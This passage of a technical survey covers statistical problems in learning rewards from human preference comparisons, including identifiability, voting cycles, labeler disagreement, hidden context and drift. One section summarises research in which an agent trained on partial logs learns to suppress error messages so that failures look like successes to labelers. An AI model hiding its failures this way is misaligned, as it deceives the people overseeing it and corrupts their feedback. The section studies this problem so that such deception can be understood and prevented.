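### Reward, attention and defaults are not separately identifiable

Estimating attention along with the reward does not solve the problem, because Xing proves that the two can't be identified separately from pairwise choices. For any rewards and any nonnegative attention multipliers, every choice probability is fitted exactly if each pair's default equals the observed log odds minus the attention multiplier times the reward difference. If defaults can vary freely, the choices therefore do not determine even which of two responses is better.

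Ruling out defaults helps us recover only the order of the rewards, not their sizes. Any rewards that rank each compared pair the way the majority does will fit, because we can adjust attention to offset differences in size. In the example, rewards of $(2,1,0)$ and $(100,1,0)$ both fit with suitable attention. We can still tell from the choices that A is best, which the Bradley–Terry fit gets wrong.

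The information matrix shows the same problem locally. For one pair with a known default and choice probability $q$, the matrix for $(\Delta,\beta)$ is

$$q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix}\beta^2&\beta\Delta\\ \beta\Delta&\Delta^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank one, like the matrix for the reward $r=abx$, because the choices determine only a product. The product was all we needed for that reward, but here it is $\beta\Delta$ and we want $\Delta$ alone.

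Restrictions on attention or defaults can restore identification. If a default depends only on which response appears on the left, swapping the order reverses its sign, so averaging each pair's log odds over both orders removes it. If there are no defaults and labelers are known to give equal attention to A–B and B–C, the ratio $\ell_{AC}/(\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC})$ gives the relative attention on A–C, and a nonzero cycle sum is evidence that attention on A–C differs. These restrictions have to come from the design of the labeling task or from assumptions about labelers, because a larger sample of the same choices cannot supply them.

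Even when attention is known, low attention makes labels less informative. In a linear model, each comparison's contribution to the information matrix is multiplied by $\beta^2$. A pair that gets a tenth of the usual attention therefore provides about a hundredth of the information, though it has full weight in $\Sigma$. Xing also derives a lower bound on the number of labels needed to tell which response is better. With a reward difference of 1 and an error probability of at most 5%, the bound is 4 labels when $\beta=1$ and 325 when $\beta=0.1$.

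This affects how developers choose comparisons. Under the standard model, an even split between responses with different features is a good reason to collect more labels. But if labelers split evenly because they don't notice the difference, more labels of the same kind add almost no information. Giving labelers more time or help checking facts would raise $\beta$ and could be far more useful.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

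Xing looked for violations of the cycle condition in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The items in this test are the models rather than individual responses, because the models recur often enough to test. Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 models, dropped the 31% that were ties, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. In the graph formed by these pairs, the largest connected part had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Fitting a score to each of its models uses 31 free parameters, which leaves 43 independent cycles to test.

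Any set of log odds splits into the closest set of score differences and a remainder that no scores can represent. The cyclic share is the squared size of the remainder divided by the total squared size, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. It is 31% in the three-response example and 4.2% in the Chatbot Arena data.

Sampling noise alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across these datasets and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. The observed share has a p-value of 0.008, and a likelihood-ratio test gave nearly the same result.

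The departure is small, however. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per vote compared with the true probabilities, where an evenly split vote carries 1 bit. No single cycle of three models stood out, given how many cycles there were. Requiring 50 votes per pair gave a p-value of 0.046, and requiring 200 gave 0.008 again. The treatment of ties had a greater effect. Counting each tie as half a win for both models raised the p-value to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess was no longer significant when Xing also included sparsely compared pairs.

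Xing acknowledges that pooling votes over prompts and voters could produce the cycles even if attention doesn't vary. Suppose voters always rank three models A, B, C on code, B, C, A on poetry and C, A, B on history. If each topic gets a third of the votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Yet a reward can explain the votes within each topic, and a reward model that sees the prompt could represent all three rankings. The Chatbot Arena result is therefore evidence against a single logistic score for each model. It is much weaker evidence about whether a reward can explain choices between responses to the same prompt, which is the question for RLHF.

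### What response times add

Xing also reanalysed a perceptual experiment by Tavares and colleagues (2017), in which the correct answer was known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The difference in closeness took whole-number values from $-3$ to 3, and the researchers recorded each choice, its response time and where the person looked.

The log odds of choosing a bar rose by 0.45 per unit of difference for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. A one-unit advantage thus gave 61% correct choices in one case and 94% in the other. In Xing's model these slopes are values of $\beta$, though they combine attention with eyesight and effort. (Differences between labelers raise further problems when the data don't record who made each choice.)

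A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as one more unit of closeness. Gaze might have influenced the choice, or people might have looked longer at the bar they were already inclined to choose.

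Xing concludes that response times could help separate a near-tie from a large difference that labelers failed to detect. The experiment shows that response time reflects the size of a visible difference, but it included no large differences that were hard to see, like the dosage error. A labeler who misses such an error might decide quickly or hesitate for other reasons. The amount of information is also modest, since the size of the difference had four possible values and knowing it exactly would provide at most 2 bits. Response times are easy to record, but developers would need pairs with known hidden errors to learn how to interpret them.

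### Richer representations can expose cycles

Whether cycles appear also depends on which responses the reward model can distinguish. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study rewards of the form $g(\phi(x,y))$, where $\phi$ is a representation of the text and $g$ turns it into a score. They split the excess loss (the loss beyond that of the true choice probabilities) into two parts. The embedding loss comes from merging responses that labelers treat differently, and the agreement cost comes from fitting a single reward to the preferences that remain after merging.

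Their example uses the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If the representation merges A and C, their results against B average out to 50%, so the merged data contain no cycle and a constant reward fits them perfectly. The excess loss, 0.038 nats when both responses are drawn at random from the three, is then entirely embedding loss. If the representation separates all three responses, there is no embedding loss, but the data contain the cycle. The best reward is still constant and the excess loss is still 0.038 nats, but all of it is now agreement cost.

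Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agreement cost that grows with the square of the cycle sums. In this example the bound is 0.012, about a third of the true value. They also show that, as a representation becomes richer, their lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They conclude that an intermediate size can be best, and in their experiments such a size often gave the lowest total loss.

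The bounds alone don't establish that conclusion. If a richer representation retains everything in the coarser one and $g$ can be any function, the richer one can reproduce every reward that the coarser one allows. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, the lowest possible total loss therefore cannot rise. The increases in the experiments probably reflect limits on $g$, imperfect training or finite data. The decomposition is still useful because it shows that a coarse representation can pass a cycle test by averaging the conflicting preferences away.

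### Replacing the reward with a general preference model

A common way to handle cycles is to stop assuming a reward. A general preference model gives each pair of responses its own choice probability, requiring only that the probability of A beating B and the probability of B beating A add up to 1. There may be no response that beats all the others, so developers need another definition of a good policy. One option is the minimax winner, the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against other policies. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the minimax winner picks each response a third of the time and wins half its comparisons against any opponent.

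This solves part of the attention problem. In Xing's three-response example, A beats both rivals 60% of the time, so A is the minimax winner, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A. However, the model learns to predict labelers' choices whether or not they paid attention. If most of them miss the dosage error and favour the dangerous answer for its format, the minimax winner will be that answer.

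A general preference model also requires labelers to compare more pairs. With a reward and a known link, the comparison graph only has to be connected, which takes nine pairs for ten responses. Without a reward, labelers must compare all 45 pairs, unless we assume that similar pairs have similar probabilities.

### Covering one good policy is no longer enough

When preferences come from a reward, pessimistic estimation needs data that cover only one good policy, and it guarantees performance relative to that policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that no method can offer this guarantee from such data for general preferences, even if it only has to decide between two candidate models.

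The proof uses one prompt and four responses, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The data contain only comparisons among $a$, $b$ and $c$, all evenly split. The two candidate models differ only in comparisons with $d$.

| Comparison | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ against $d$ | even | $d$ always wins |
| $b$ against $d$ | $d$ always wins | even |
| $c$ against $d$ | $c$ always wins | $d$ always wins |

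Always choosing $a$ is a minimax winner under the first model, and always choosing $b$ is one under the second. Both responses can be common in the data, so in each case the data cover a good policy well. But the data have the same distribution under both models, so no number of comparisons can determine which policy to choose. Mixing responses doesn't solve the problem, because even the safest mixture, which picks $b$ half the time and $c$ and $d$ a quarter of the time each, loses to some opponent 62.5% of the time under either model.

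This could not happen if preferences came from a reward. If choices between each pair of $a$, $b$ and $c$ were evenly split, their rewards would be equal. $d$ could then be better or worse than all three, but comparisons with $d$ could not rank one of them above another. Under general preferences, how good a response is depends on which responses it could be compared with, including those missing from the data.

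Huang and colleagues therefore require the data to cover opponents as well. One sufficient condition limits the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{MW}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}$$

for every policy $\pi$ under consideration, where $\pi_{\text{MW}}$ is the minimax winner and both responses in each comparison come from the starting model. If no policy makes any response more than 16 times as probable as the starting model does, this ratio can still reach 256.

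Their algorithm fits a preference model and then improves a policy by repeatedly playing it against itself, with a penalty that strongly discourages responses rare under the starting model. They also prove that it works well under a weaker condition, namely that the final policy's strongest opponent, or one almost as strong, stays reasonably close to the starting model. Nobody can check this condition directly before training, because it depends on both the final policy and the unknown preferences.

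### The price in labels

General preference models also need more labels when a reward does exist. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, illustrate this with $K$ responses, $n$ labels for every pair, and a true choice probability equal to one half plus the difference in reward. A general preference model estimates each probability from that pair's $n$ labels alone, while a reward model combines all the comparisons that involve either response. The paper's upper bound on the largest error is larger for the general model by a factor of order $\sqrt K$.

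Comparing upper bounds could be misleading, but a direct calculation gives a similar answer. When the responses are about equally good, the standard error of an estimated choice probability is $\sqrt{K/2}$ times as large without the reward assumption, so with ten responses the general model needs five times as many labels for the same precision. This example uses the least structured kind of general preference model. A neural network that learns from similar pairs would need fewer labels, but how many fewer depends on whether its assumptions are right.

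If no reward exists, a reward model has an error that more data cannot remove, so the choice between it and a general preference model depends on the size of the cycles and the number of labels. Xing's Chatbot Arena figures allow a rough comparison. Giving each of the 74 pairs its own probability adds 43 free parameters to the Bradley–Terry model. By the usual large-sample approximation, estimating them from 15,001 votes adds about 0.0021 bits to the prediction loss per new vote, while removing the misfit subtracts about 0.0013. Although the test rejects the Bradley–Terry model, that model would probably still predict new votes between the same pairs slightly better. The general model would start to do better at about 23,000 votes.

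## Context the data do not record

Even if each labeler's choices follow a reward function, the pooled choices may not fit any single reward function. Pooled data usually don't show who made each choice, how much of the system's behavior that person saw, or what they believed about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) call these unrecorded influences hidden context.

### Labelers who disagree

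Suppose 60% of labelers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes mistakes, and labelers compare all three pairs equally often.

| Comparison | Actual choice | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to each rival, but B has the highest fitted reward, at 1.55, compared with 1.24 for A and 0 for C. As in the example with uneven attention, the fit ranks responses by average win rate, which is 70% for B and 60% for A.

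A Borda count, a voting rule that gives a response one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it, produces the same ranking. With 100 labelers, B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with the general result that averaging over hidden context is equivalent to a Borda count. The result concerns unlimited data, so more labels of the same kind would not put A first.

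A different choice of pairs could change the order of A and B. If labelers compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would rank A above B. If developers draw both responses independently from one model, the fit ranks A above B exactly when C makes up less than a fifth of that model's responses. Nobody ranks C first, and training tends to make such responses rarer, so new comparisons from the trained model could reverse the ranking even though nobody's preferences had changed.

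B is a sensible compromise if the 60% only slightly prefer A to B and the 40% detest A, but error-free choices give no evidence about how strong either group's preference is.

Noisy choices do reflect strength, but pooling them underweights strong preferences. Suppose 15% of labelers use a screen reader and prefer an answer without tables by a reward difference of 5, while the other 85% prefer the version with tables by 0.5. The average reward is higher without tables, by 0.33. But the screen-reader users can contribute at most 15 points to the pooled choice share, however strongly they feel, and the version without tables wins only 47% of comparisons. (Averaging rewards in this way assumes that all labelers are equally noisy, since the noise sets each person's scale.)

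Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, list the down-weighting of minority groups among the known defects of pooled feedback. They note that such defects have led to calls for collecting preferences by group or by individual. If each person's reward is linear in shared features, averaging the rewards averages their feature weights. Developers would still have to decide how much each person's reward counts, and they cannot settle that from any dataset of choices.

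### Responses that appeal to the same people

One way to represent disagreement is to treat the rewards as random across labelers. In the correlated probit model, the rewards $X_1,\dots,X_k$ that a labeler gives to $k$ responses follow a joint normal distribution with means $\mu_i$ and covariances $\omega_{ij}$. This extends the Gaussian reward model, which gave each response its own variance, by letting people who like one response also tend to like or dislike another. The choice probability for a pair is

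$$P(i\text{ chosen over }j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\omega_{ii}+\omega_{jj}-2\omega_{ij}}}\right).$$

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that for $k \geq 3$ responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give the same pairwise probabilities. This is plausible because the model has $k-2$ more unknowns than there are pairs, even after we fix the shift and scale, which don't affect the probabilities. Pairwise majorities still determine the order of the means, but not the covariances.

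If all the means are equal, labelers split evenly on every pair, whatever the covariances are. For example, if two nearly identical technical answers and one plain answer are equally popular on average, the pairwise choices look the same as they would if labelers' tastes for the three answers were unrelated.

Asking labelers to pick the best of three separates these cases. If tastes are unrelated, each answer wins a third of the time. If the technical answers appeal to the same people, the plain answer wins half the time and the technical ones share the rest. A few dozen choices would be enough to tell the difference. With equal means, the probability that response $i$ is the best of three is

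$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between its advantages over the two rivals. The choice frequency therefore reveals $\rho$.

The general proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues has a similar structure. Pairwise choices determine the mean of each reward difference relative to its standard deviation, and three-way choices then determine the correlations between the differences. Each reward difference is the sum of the other two, so we can picture the three as sides of a triangle whose lengths are the standard deviations and whose angles are set by the correlations. The angles determine the triangle's proportions. With more than three responses, neighbouring triangles share sides, so a single scale sets the size of all of them.

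The number of three-way rankings their estimator needs grows as $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, and they prove that no method can do much better in $k$ or $\varepsilon$. The upper bound also contains a factor of $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three responses. Halving $\gamma$ multiplies the bound by about 17 million, so the bound is of little use when some responses are clearly better than others.

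In the experiments, each model took a person's ranking of four items as input and predicted that person's choice between two others. On simulated data with equal means and random covariances, the model trained on best-of-three choices was right 67% of the time. The same model trained on pairs scored 51%, and a logit model, which assumes independent rewards, scored 50%.

On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, a probit model trained on best-of-three choices beat one trained on pairs by 1 to 5 points, but it rarely beat the simpler logit model. For the most-rated Netflix films, the best-of-three probit and the logit both reached 61%, while the pairwise probit reached 56%. Most of the predictable variation in these datasets seems to come from some items being better liked overall.

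Correlations matter more when a system can offer several options. The best two-item sushi menu was two kinds of tuna under the logit model, but tuna and sea urchin under the correlated model. Sea urchin divides people but appeals to many who don't care for tuna.

### Adapting to a new labeler

Developers could train a model to infer a new labeler's reward from a few example choices in its input, without retraining, instead of modelling the whole population. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) call this in-context reward adaptation in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They claim that such adaptation is fundamentally impossible for unseen labelers if the examples contain only binary choices, but their proof covers a much narrower case.

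The theorem concerns a transformer with one layer of linear attention. Let $s_j$ be $1$ if the labeler picks the first response in example $j$ and $-1$ otherwise, and let $z_j$ be the difference vector. The model averages $s_jz_j$ over the examples, multiplies the result by a matrix fixed during training, and uses the product as an estimate of the labeler's weights. With unlimited examples, the average converges to

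$$m(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\tanh(\tfrac12\theta^\top z)\,z\big].$$

The model is right for every labeler only if a single matrix maps $m(\theta)$ back to $\theta$ for every $\theta$. In general no matrix can do this, because tanh levels off.

With a single feature that always differs by one unit, $m(\theta)=\tanh(\theta/2)$. Multiplying $m(\theta)$ by 2 estimates $\theta$ well when preferences are weak. But if the true weight is 4, the estimate is 1.93, and the predicted choice probability is 87% instead of 98%.

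The theorem shows a limitation of one architecture, not of binary labels. Applying the inverse of tanh to the same average would recover the weight exactly. More generally, the derivative of $m(\theta)$ is twice the information matrix, so the average determines the weights whenever the difference vectors span the feature space. Ordinary logistic regression on the new labeler's own choices would find them.

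Sun and colleagues remove the bias by adding response times. They assume that a labeler accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts at a rate equal to the reward difference $\Delta$, and decides when the total reaches $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. If $s$ is the choice and $t$ the time it takes, then

$$\mathbb E[s]=\tanh(\Delta/2),\qquad \mathbb E[t]=\frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta},\qquad \Delta=\frac{\mathbb E[s]}{2\,\mathbb E[t]}.$$

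Dividing the average choice by the average time cancels the tanh and leaves an expression that is linear in the labeler's weights, so a fixed matrix can recover them.

The averages must come from several labelers with the same reward who judge the same pair. The log odds of their choices would also equal $\Delta$, so repeated labels could remove the bias without timing data. Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. At a reward difference of 5, 20 labelers would all agree 87% of the time, which makes the estimated log odds infinite, while their average time still gives a finite estimate. These estimates rely on the model of how people decide, which has some support from the perceptual experiment in which easier judgments took less time.

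Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a standard transformer that the theorem does not cover. Adding response times raised its accuracy from 69% to 88% on simulated labelers unlike those in training, but lowered it from 93% to 91% on familiar kinds of labeler. They then used data from 42 people choosing between gambles over two foods. With 16 example choices from a group held out of training, accuracy was 63% without response times and 71% with them. The gain looks useful, but part of it may come from how GPT-2 generalises to unfamiliar labelers rather than from information missing from the choices.

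### What the labeler saw

Labelers may also judge a system without seeing everything it did. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, an agent's task is to install software, and the labeler sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a log without errors might mean that it hid a failure or never tried the installation.

Write $B(h\mid o)$ for the probability that the labeler assigns to a history $h$ after observing $o$, and $G(h)$ for the true total reward of that history. The paper assumes that labelers compare expected rewards under these beliefs:

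$$P(o_1\text{ chosen over }o_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_h B(h\mid o_1)G(h)-\sum_h B(h\mid o_2)G(h)\Big).$$

A standard fit ignores the beliefs and learns how good each history looks. In the installation example, an agent trained on that reward learns to suppress errors if labelers are not suspicious enough. In a similar example, labelers who are too suspicious of a silent log teach the agent to produce long reports that they would rather not read. The paper proves that, when each history always produces the same observation, the trained policy either makes labelers overestimate it more, gives up true reward to make them underestimate it less, or does both. (This applies when neither the truly optimal policy nor the trained one is optimal by the other's standard.)

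Knowing the labelers' beliefs helps but may not be enough. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and labelers consider the two histories equally likely. Their choices then determine only the average of the two histories' rewards. Rewards of 5 for each history fit the choices as well as rewards of $-2$ without suppressed errors and 12 with them. An agent trained on the second pair would learn to hide errors.

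The paper uses "ambiguity" for the set of undetectable changes to $G$, which are those that average to zero under the beliefs for every observation and that some reward on individual states could produce. The ambiguity plays the same role as the null space of $\Sigma$ in the linear model. If it contains only zero, the choices determine $G$ up to a constant, and small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the estimated rewards. The bound on the reward errors grows as the beliefs get closer to leaving a nonzero ambiguity.

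In four small simulations with known beliefs, the standard fit never led to the optimal policy, while a fit that used the beliefs led to it in three. Its one failure and one of its successes occurred where some ambiguity remained, and the paper attributes that success to luck.

### What the labeler expected from the agent

Labelers who see everything may still differ in what they expect the agent to do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. A labeler who trusts the car to drive perfectly prefers the short road. If the trained car drives imperfectly, following that preference could send it over the edge.

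The regret model assumes that labelers judge an action as if the agent would behave optimally afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the policy that the labeler imagines. This makes expectations and rewards hard to separate. Suppose a risky action leads to a win or a loss, and a loss is worth $-1$. An expected value of 0.8 could come from a labeler who gives the agent a 90% chance of winning and values a win at 1, or from one who gives it a 60% chance and values a win at 2. Both would make the same choices between the risky action and any safe one.

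In their theory, the ideal belief is the one whose resulting comparisons lead to the best trained policy. This may differ from a belief in optimal behaviour, because limited data or a weak model can keep the agent from behaving optimally. If a labeler's estimate of one action's value is off by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is here the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.1 could cost up to 10. The theorem assumes error-free comparisons of single steps and a policy that can follow them all.

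In a human study, Dandekar and colleagues also found that priming people about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In their simulations, beliefs about those abilities that were closest to the ideal usually produced the best policy. Telling labelers how well the agent is likely to perform could therefore help, though developers would have to predict its performance before training.

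### An error that more comparisons do not remove

Developers may also have an inaccurate model of the situation that labelers are judging. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a hidden state, such as a user's intentions, that developers must estimate from observations. Choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with features averaged over the correct beliefs about that state, but the developers compute the features from an approximate model.

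Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the estimated beliefs. Up to logarithms and constants that depend on the problem, the bound on the error in the reward weights has the form

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\gamma$ is again the flattest slope of the logistic curve. More comparisons shrink only the first term. Halving the second requires a fourfold reduction in the belief error.

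Zolnouri and Cayci note that this is only an upper bound, but some error can remain however many comparisons there are. For example, if the approximate model overstates every feature difference by 25%, the fitted weights converge to 80% of their true values.

The theorem also requires the influence of past hidden states to decay quickly, so that old estimation errors fade. A user's goal or expertise does not meet this condition if it stays fixed.

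### When prompt writers differ in their preferences

In much preference data, the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses. This causes confounding if the same unrecorded trait affects both.

Suppose half of all labelers are medical experts. Experts write 90% of the niche prompts and prefer technical answers 90% of the time. Other labelers write the remaining 10% and prefer technical answers 20% of the time. On niche prompts, the technical answer wins $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.2$, or 83%, of comparisons. If developers assigned the same prompts to labelers at random, it would win 55%.

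The 83% is accurate for the people who currently ask niche questions. It becomes misleading if more non-experts start asking them, or if developers conclude that everyone wants technical answers to them. If the data record expertise, developers can estimate the choice probability within each group and average the two, weighted by each group's share of the population, which gives 55%.

The correction requires evidence from both groups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require latent positivity within each group, meaning that every combination of prompt and response features can occur in that group's comparisons. A pooled dataset can contain every combination and still fail this condition, because each group may have judged only its own kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also require that no other unrecorded trait affects both the prompts and the choices.

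If each group's reward is linear, a weaker condition is enough. Each group's own difference vectors must span the directions we want to evaluate. We use each group's information matrix to measure its overlap, because pooling the matrices across groups could hide directions that one group's vectors don't cover.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect on HH-RLHF, which contains prompts about helpfulness and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They used a version to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so that both kinds of prompt had labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They then varied the share of training prompts that matched the labeler's objective from 50%, where prompts are effectively random, to 100%. At 100%, all three models did well on matched prompts but scored just under 55% on mismatched ones.

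Accuracy on mismatched prompts rose as the training data included more of them. A model that learned a shared representation of the text, with a separate output for each objective, did significantly better than one that received the objective as an extra input. A third model also trained the shared representation to make the objective hard to predict from it, which helped further when confounding was strong. But none of these designs made up for a complete lack of overlap. All three models also used each labeler's objective, which ordinary datasets don't record.

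### Identifiers, repeated labels and assigned prompts

Anonymous data with one label per person cannot show whether 60% of labelers always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or whether every labeler picks A 60% of the time. If developers ask each person twice, the two answers always match in the first case but match only 52% of the time in the second, provided that people don't just repeat an answer they remember. This test requires both identifiers and repeated labels, but other remedies don't require both.

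| Goal | Labeler identifiers | Repeated labels | Assigned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate disagreement from noise | Yes | The same person judges a pair twice | No |
| Learn correlations from best-of-three choices | No | Many people judge each set of three | No |
| Learn one labeler's linear reward | Yes | No, if the pairs span the features | No |
| Adapt to a labeler using response times | Group labels | Several people per group judge each pair | No |
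| Correct for confounding by group | Group labels | No | Only if a group never writes some kind of prompt |
| Estimate the population's average choice without group labels | No | No | Yes, at random |

Assigning prompts at random removes the link between prompts and preferences, but labelers still disagree, so a pooled fit still produces a Borda count. None of the three remedies corrects for what labelers couldn't see. A labeler who sees the same incomplete log again will probably make the same mistake. To correct for this, developers need to record what each labeler saw and model what they inferred from it, or pay for some judgments based on the full history.

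## Preferences that change over time

A labeler who judges the same pair twice may give a different answer by mistake, or because the labeler's preferences have changed. Change over time in the preferences that generate the comparisons is called drift. To allow for it, let the reward weights depend on the time $t$ of the comparison:

$$P(y_1\text{ chosen over }y_2\mid x,t)=\sigma(\theta_t^\top z).$$

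If $\theta_t$ can change by any amount at any time, comparisons do not identify it. Suppose labelers make 20 comparisons a day and the model has 4,096 features. Each day's difference vectors span at most 20 dimensions, and each new day adds another 4,096 unknown weights. Even with a single feature that differs by one unit, 20 comparisons give a standard error of about 0.45 for that day's weight, and another year of data doesn't reduce that error. Learning the current weights therefore requires some limit on how fast they change.

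### What a pooled fit estimates

Most developers ignore the dates and fit one set of weights to all the comparisons. Suppose period $t$ supplies $n_t$ comparisons whose difference vectors have matrix $\Sigma_t$. With unlimited data in these proportions, the pooled estimate $\hat\theta$ sets the average gradient to zero:

$$\sum_t n_t\,\mathbb E_t\Big[\big(\sigma(\theta_t^\top z)-\sigma(\hat\theta^\top z)\big)z\Big]=0.$$

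When rewards are small, $\sigma(u)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac u4$, and the equation becomes $\sum_t n_t\Sigma_t(\theta_t-\hat\theta)=0$. Its solution is

$$\hat\theta=\Big(\sum_t n_t\Sigma_t\Big)^{-1}\sum_t n_t\Sigma_t\,\theta_t.$$

The pooled estimate is an average of the weights in each period, and each period counts in proportion to the information collected in it.

Suppose the two responses in each comparison always differ by one unit of a single feature, whose weight is 1 for the first 80% of the data and $-1$ for the rest. Labelers choose the response with more of the feature 73% of the time at first and 27% later, or 64% overall. The pooled estimate of the weight is $\log(0.64/0.36)$, or about 0.57, close to the 0.6 given by the small-reward formula. If the later preferences are the current ones, the model predicts 64% where the true figure is 27%. More data in the same proportions would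 reduce the variance of the estimate but would not correct this error.

Averaging can also distort the relative weights of features. Suppose features A and B always matter equally, but both weights double from 1 to 2 between two periods. If labelers compare only responses that differ in A during the first period and only responses that differ in B during the second, the fitted model gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 2. If one response is better by 1.5 units of A and another is better by one unit of B, labelers in the second period prefer the first response 73% of the time, but the model predicts 38%.

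Held-out comparisons from the same dataset would not reveal the mistake, because constant weights of 1 and 2 predict every recorded choice probability correctly. The labelers' values may not have changed either, since weights also double if later labelers make fewer errors, perhaps because they have more time per comparison.

The pooled weight can even lie outside the range of the true ones. For example, the pairs in the first period might all differ by one unit in both A and B, with choices implying that the two weights add up to 2. The pairs in the second period might differ only in A, with choices implying that A's weight is 2. The pooled fit then gives B a weight of zero, although B mattered in both periods.

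In both examples with two features, the pooled matrix $\Sigma$ has full rank and shows good overlap. The gap appears only in the matrices for the separate periods. We can learn the current weights from recent data only if the difference vectors within the current time window span the directions we want to evaluate. Older comparisons can fill a gap only if we assume the relevant weights have stayed nearly constant.

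### The balance between noise and staleness

A simple remedy is to fit only the comparisons from the last $w$ periods. A short window leaves few comparisons, while a long one includes outdated preferences. Suppose each period supplies $m$ comparisons that differ by one unit in a single feature, rewards are near zero, and the weight moves steadily by $\delta$ per period. The estimate has variance $4/(mw)$. Its comparisons are about $w/2$ periods old on average, so it lags behind the current weight by about $\delta w/2$. The mean squared error is

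$$\frac{4}{mw}+\frac{\delta^2w^2}{4},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\quad w=\frac{2}{(m\delta^2)^{1/3}}.$$

With 100 comparisons per period and a drift of 0.01, the best window is about nine periods long and the root-mean-square error is 0.08. Using only the latest period would give a standard error of 0.2. Using 100 periods would reduce the standard error to 0.02, but the estimate would be off by 0.5.

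With the best window, the error is $\sqrt3\,(\delta/m)^{1/3}$. Halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons per period, and a longer history doesn't help. If preferences change abruptly, the best window starts at the change, but developers may not know when it happened.

Discounting replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one, by multiplying the loss of a comparison that is $k$ periods old by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. (This $\gamma$ is a discount factor for the age of data, not the slope of the link or the discount on later rewards.) With a long history, discounting has the same variance and average age as a window of $w$ periods when

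$$\gamma=\frac{w-1}{w+1}.$$

A nine-period window corresponds to $\gamma=0.8$, and $\gamma=0.95$ corresponds to 39 periods.

Discounting older comparisons does not make up for missing overlap. If labelers compare A only in the first period and B only in the second, discounting multiplies all the evidence about A by the same factor, so the estimate of A's weight stays at 1. Using a window that covers only the second period would at least make it clear that A's current weight is undetermined. A single discount factor also treats all weights the same, although labelers' taste in tone might change quickly while their view of factual errors stays the same.

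### Non-Stationary DPO

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to direct preference optimization. For a comparison made at time $t_i$, let $h_\pi$ be the winner's value of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ minus the loser's. If $T$ is the current time, their method, Non-Stationary DPO, minimises

$$-\sum_i\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\big(h_\pi(x_i,y_{w,i},y_{l,i})\big).$$

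As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary loss. The method requires a date for each comparison but no model of how preferences move.

The theorem covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from normalisation. It assumes that the features and weights are bounded and that the weights sum to zero. It also assumes that the starting model's responses vary in every feature direction, and that the number of comparisons at each time step stays between two fixed limits. The total movement of the weights, $\sum_t\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|$, must not exceed a known budget $B_T$.

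The condition on time steps concerns only the number of comparisons, so a dataset with A first and B later would meet it. Drawing the pairs in every period from the same prompts and the same model would rule out such a dataset.

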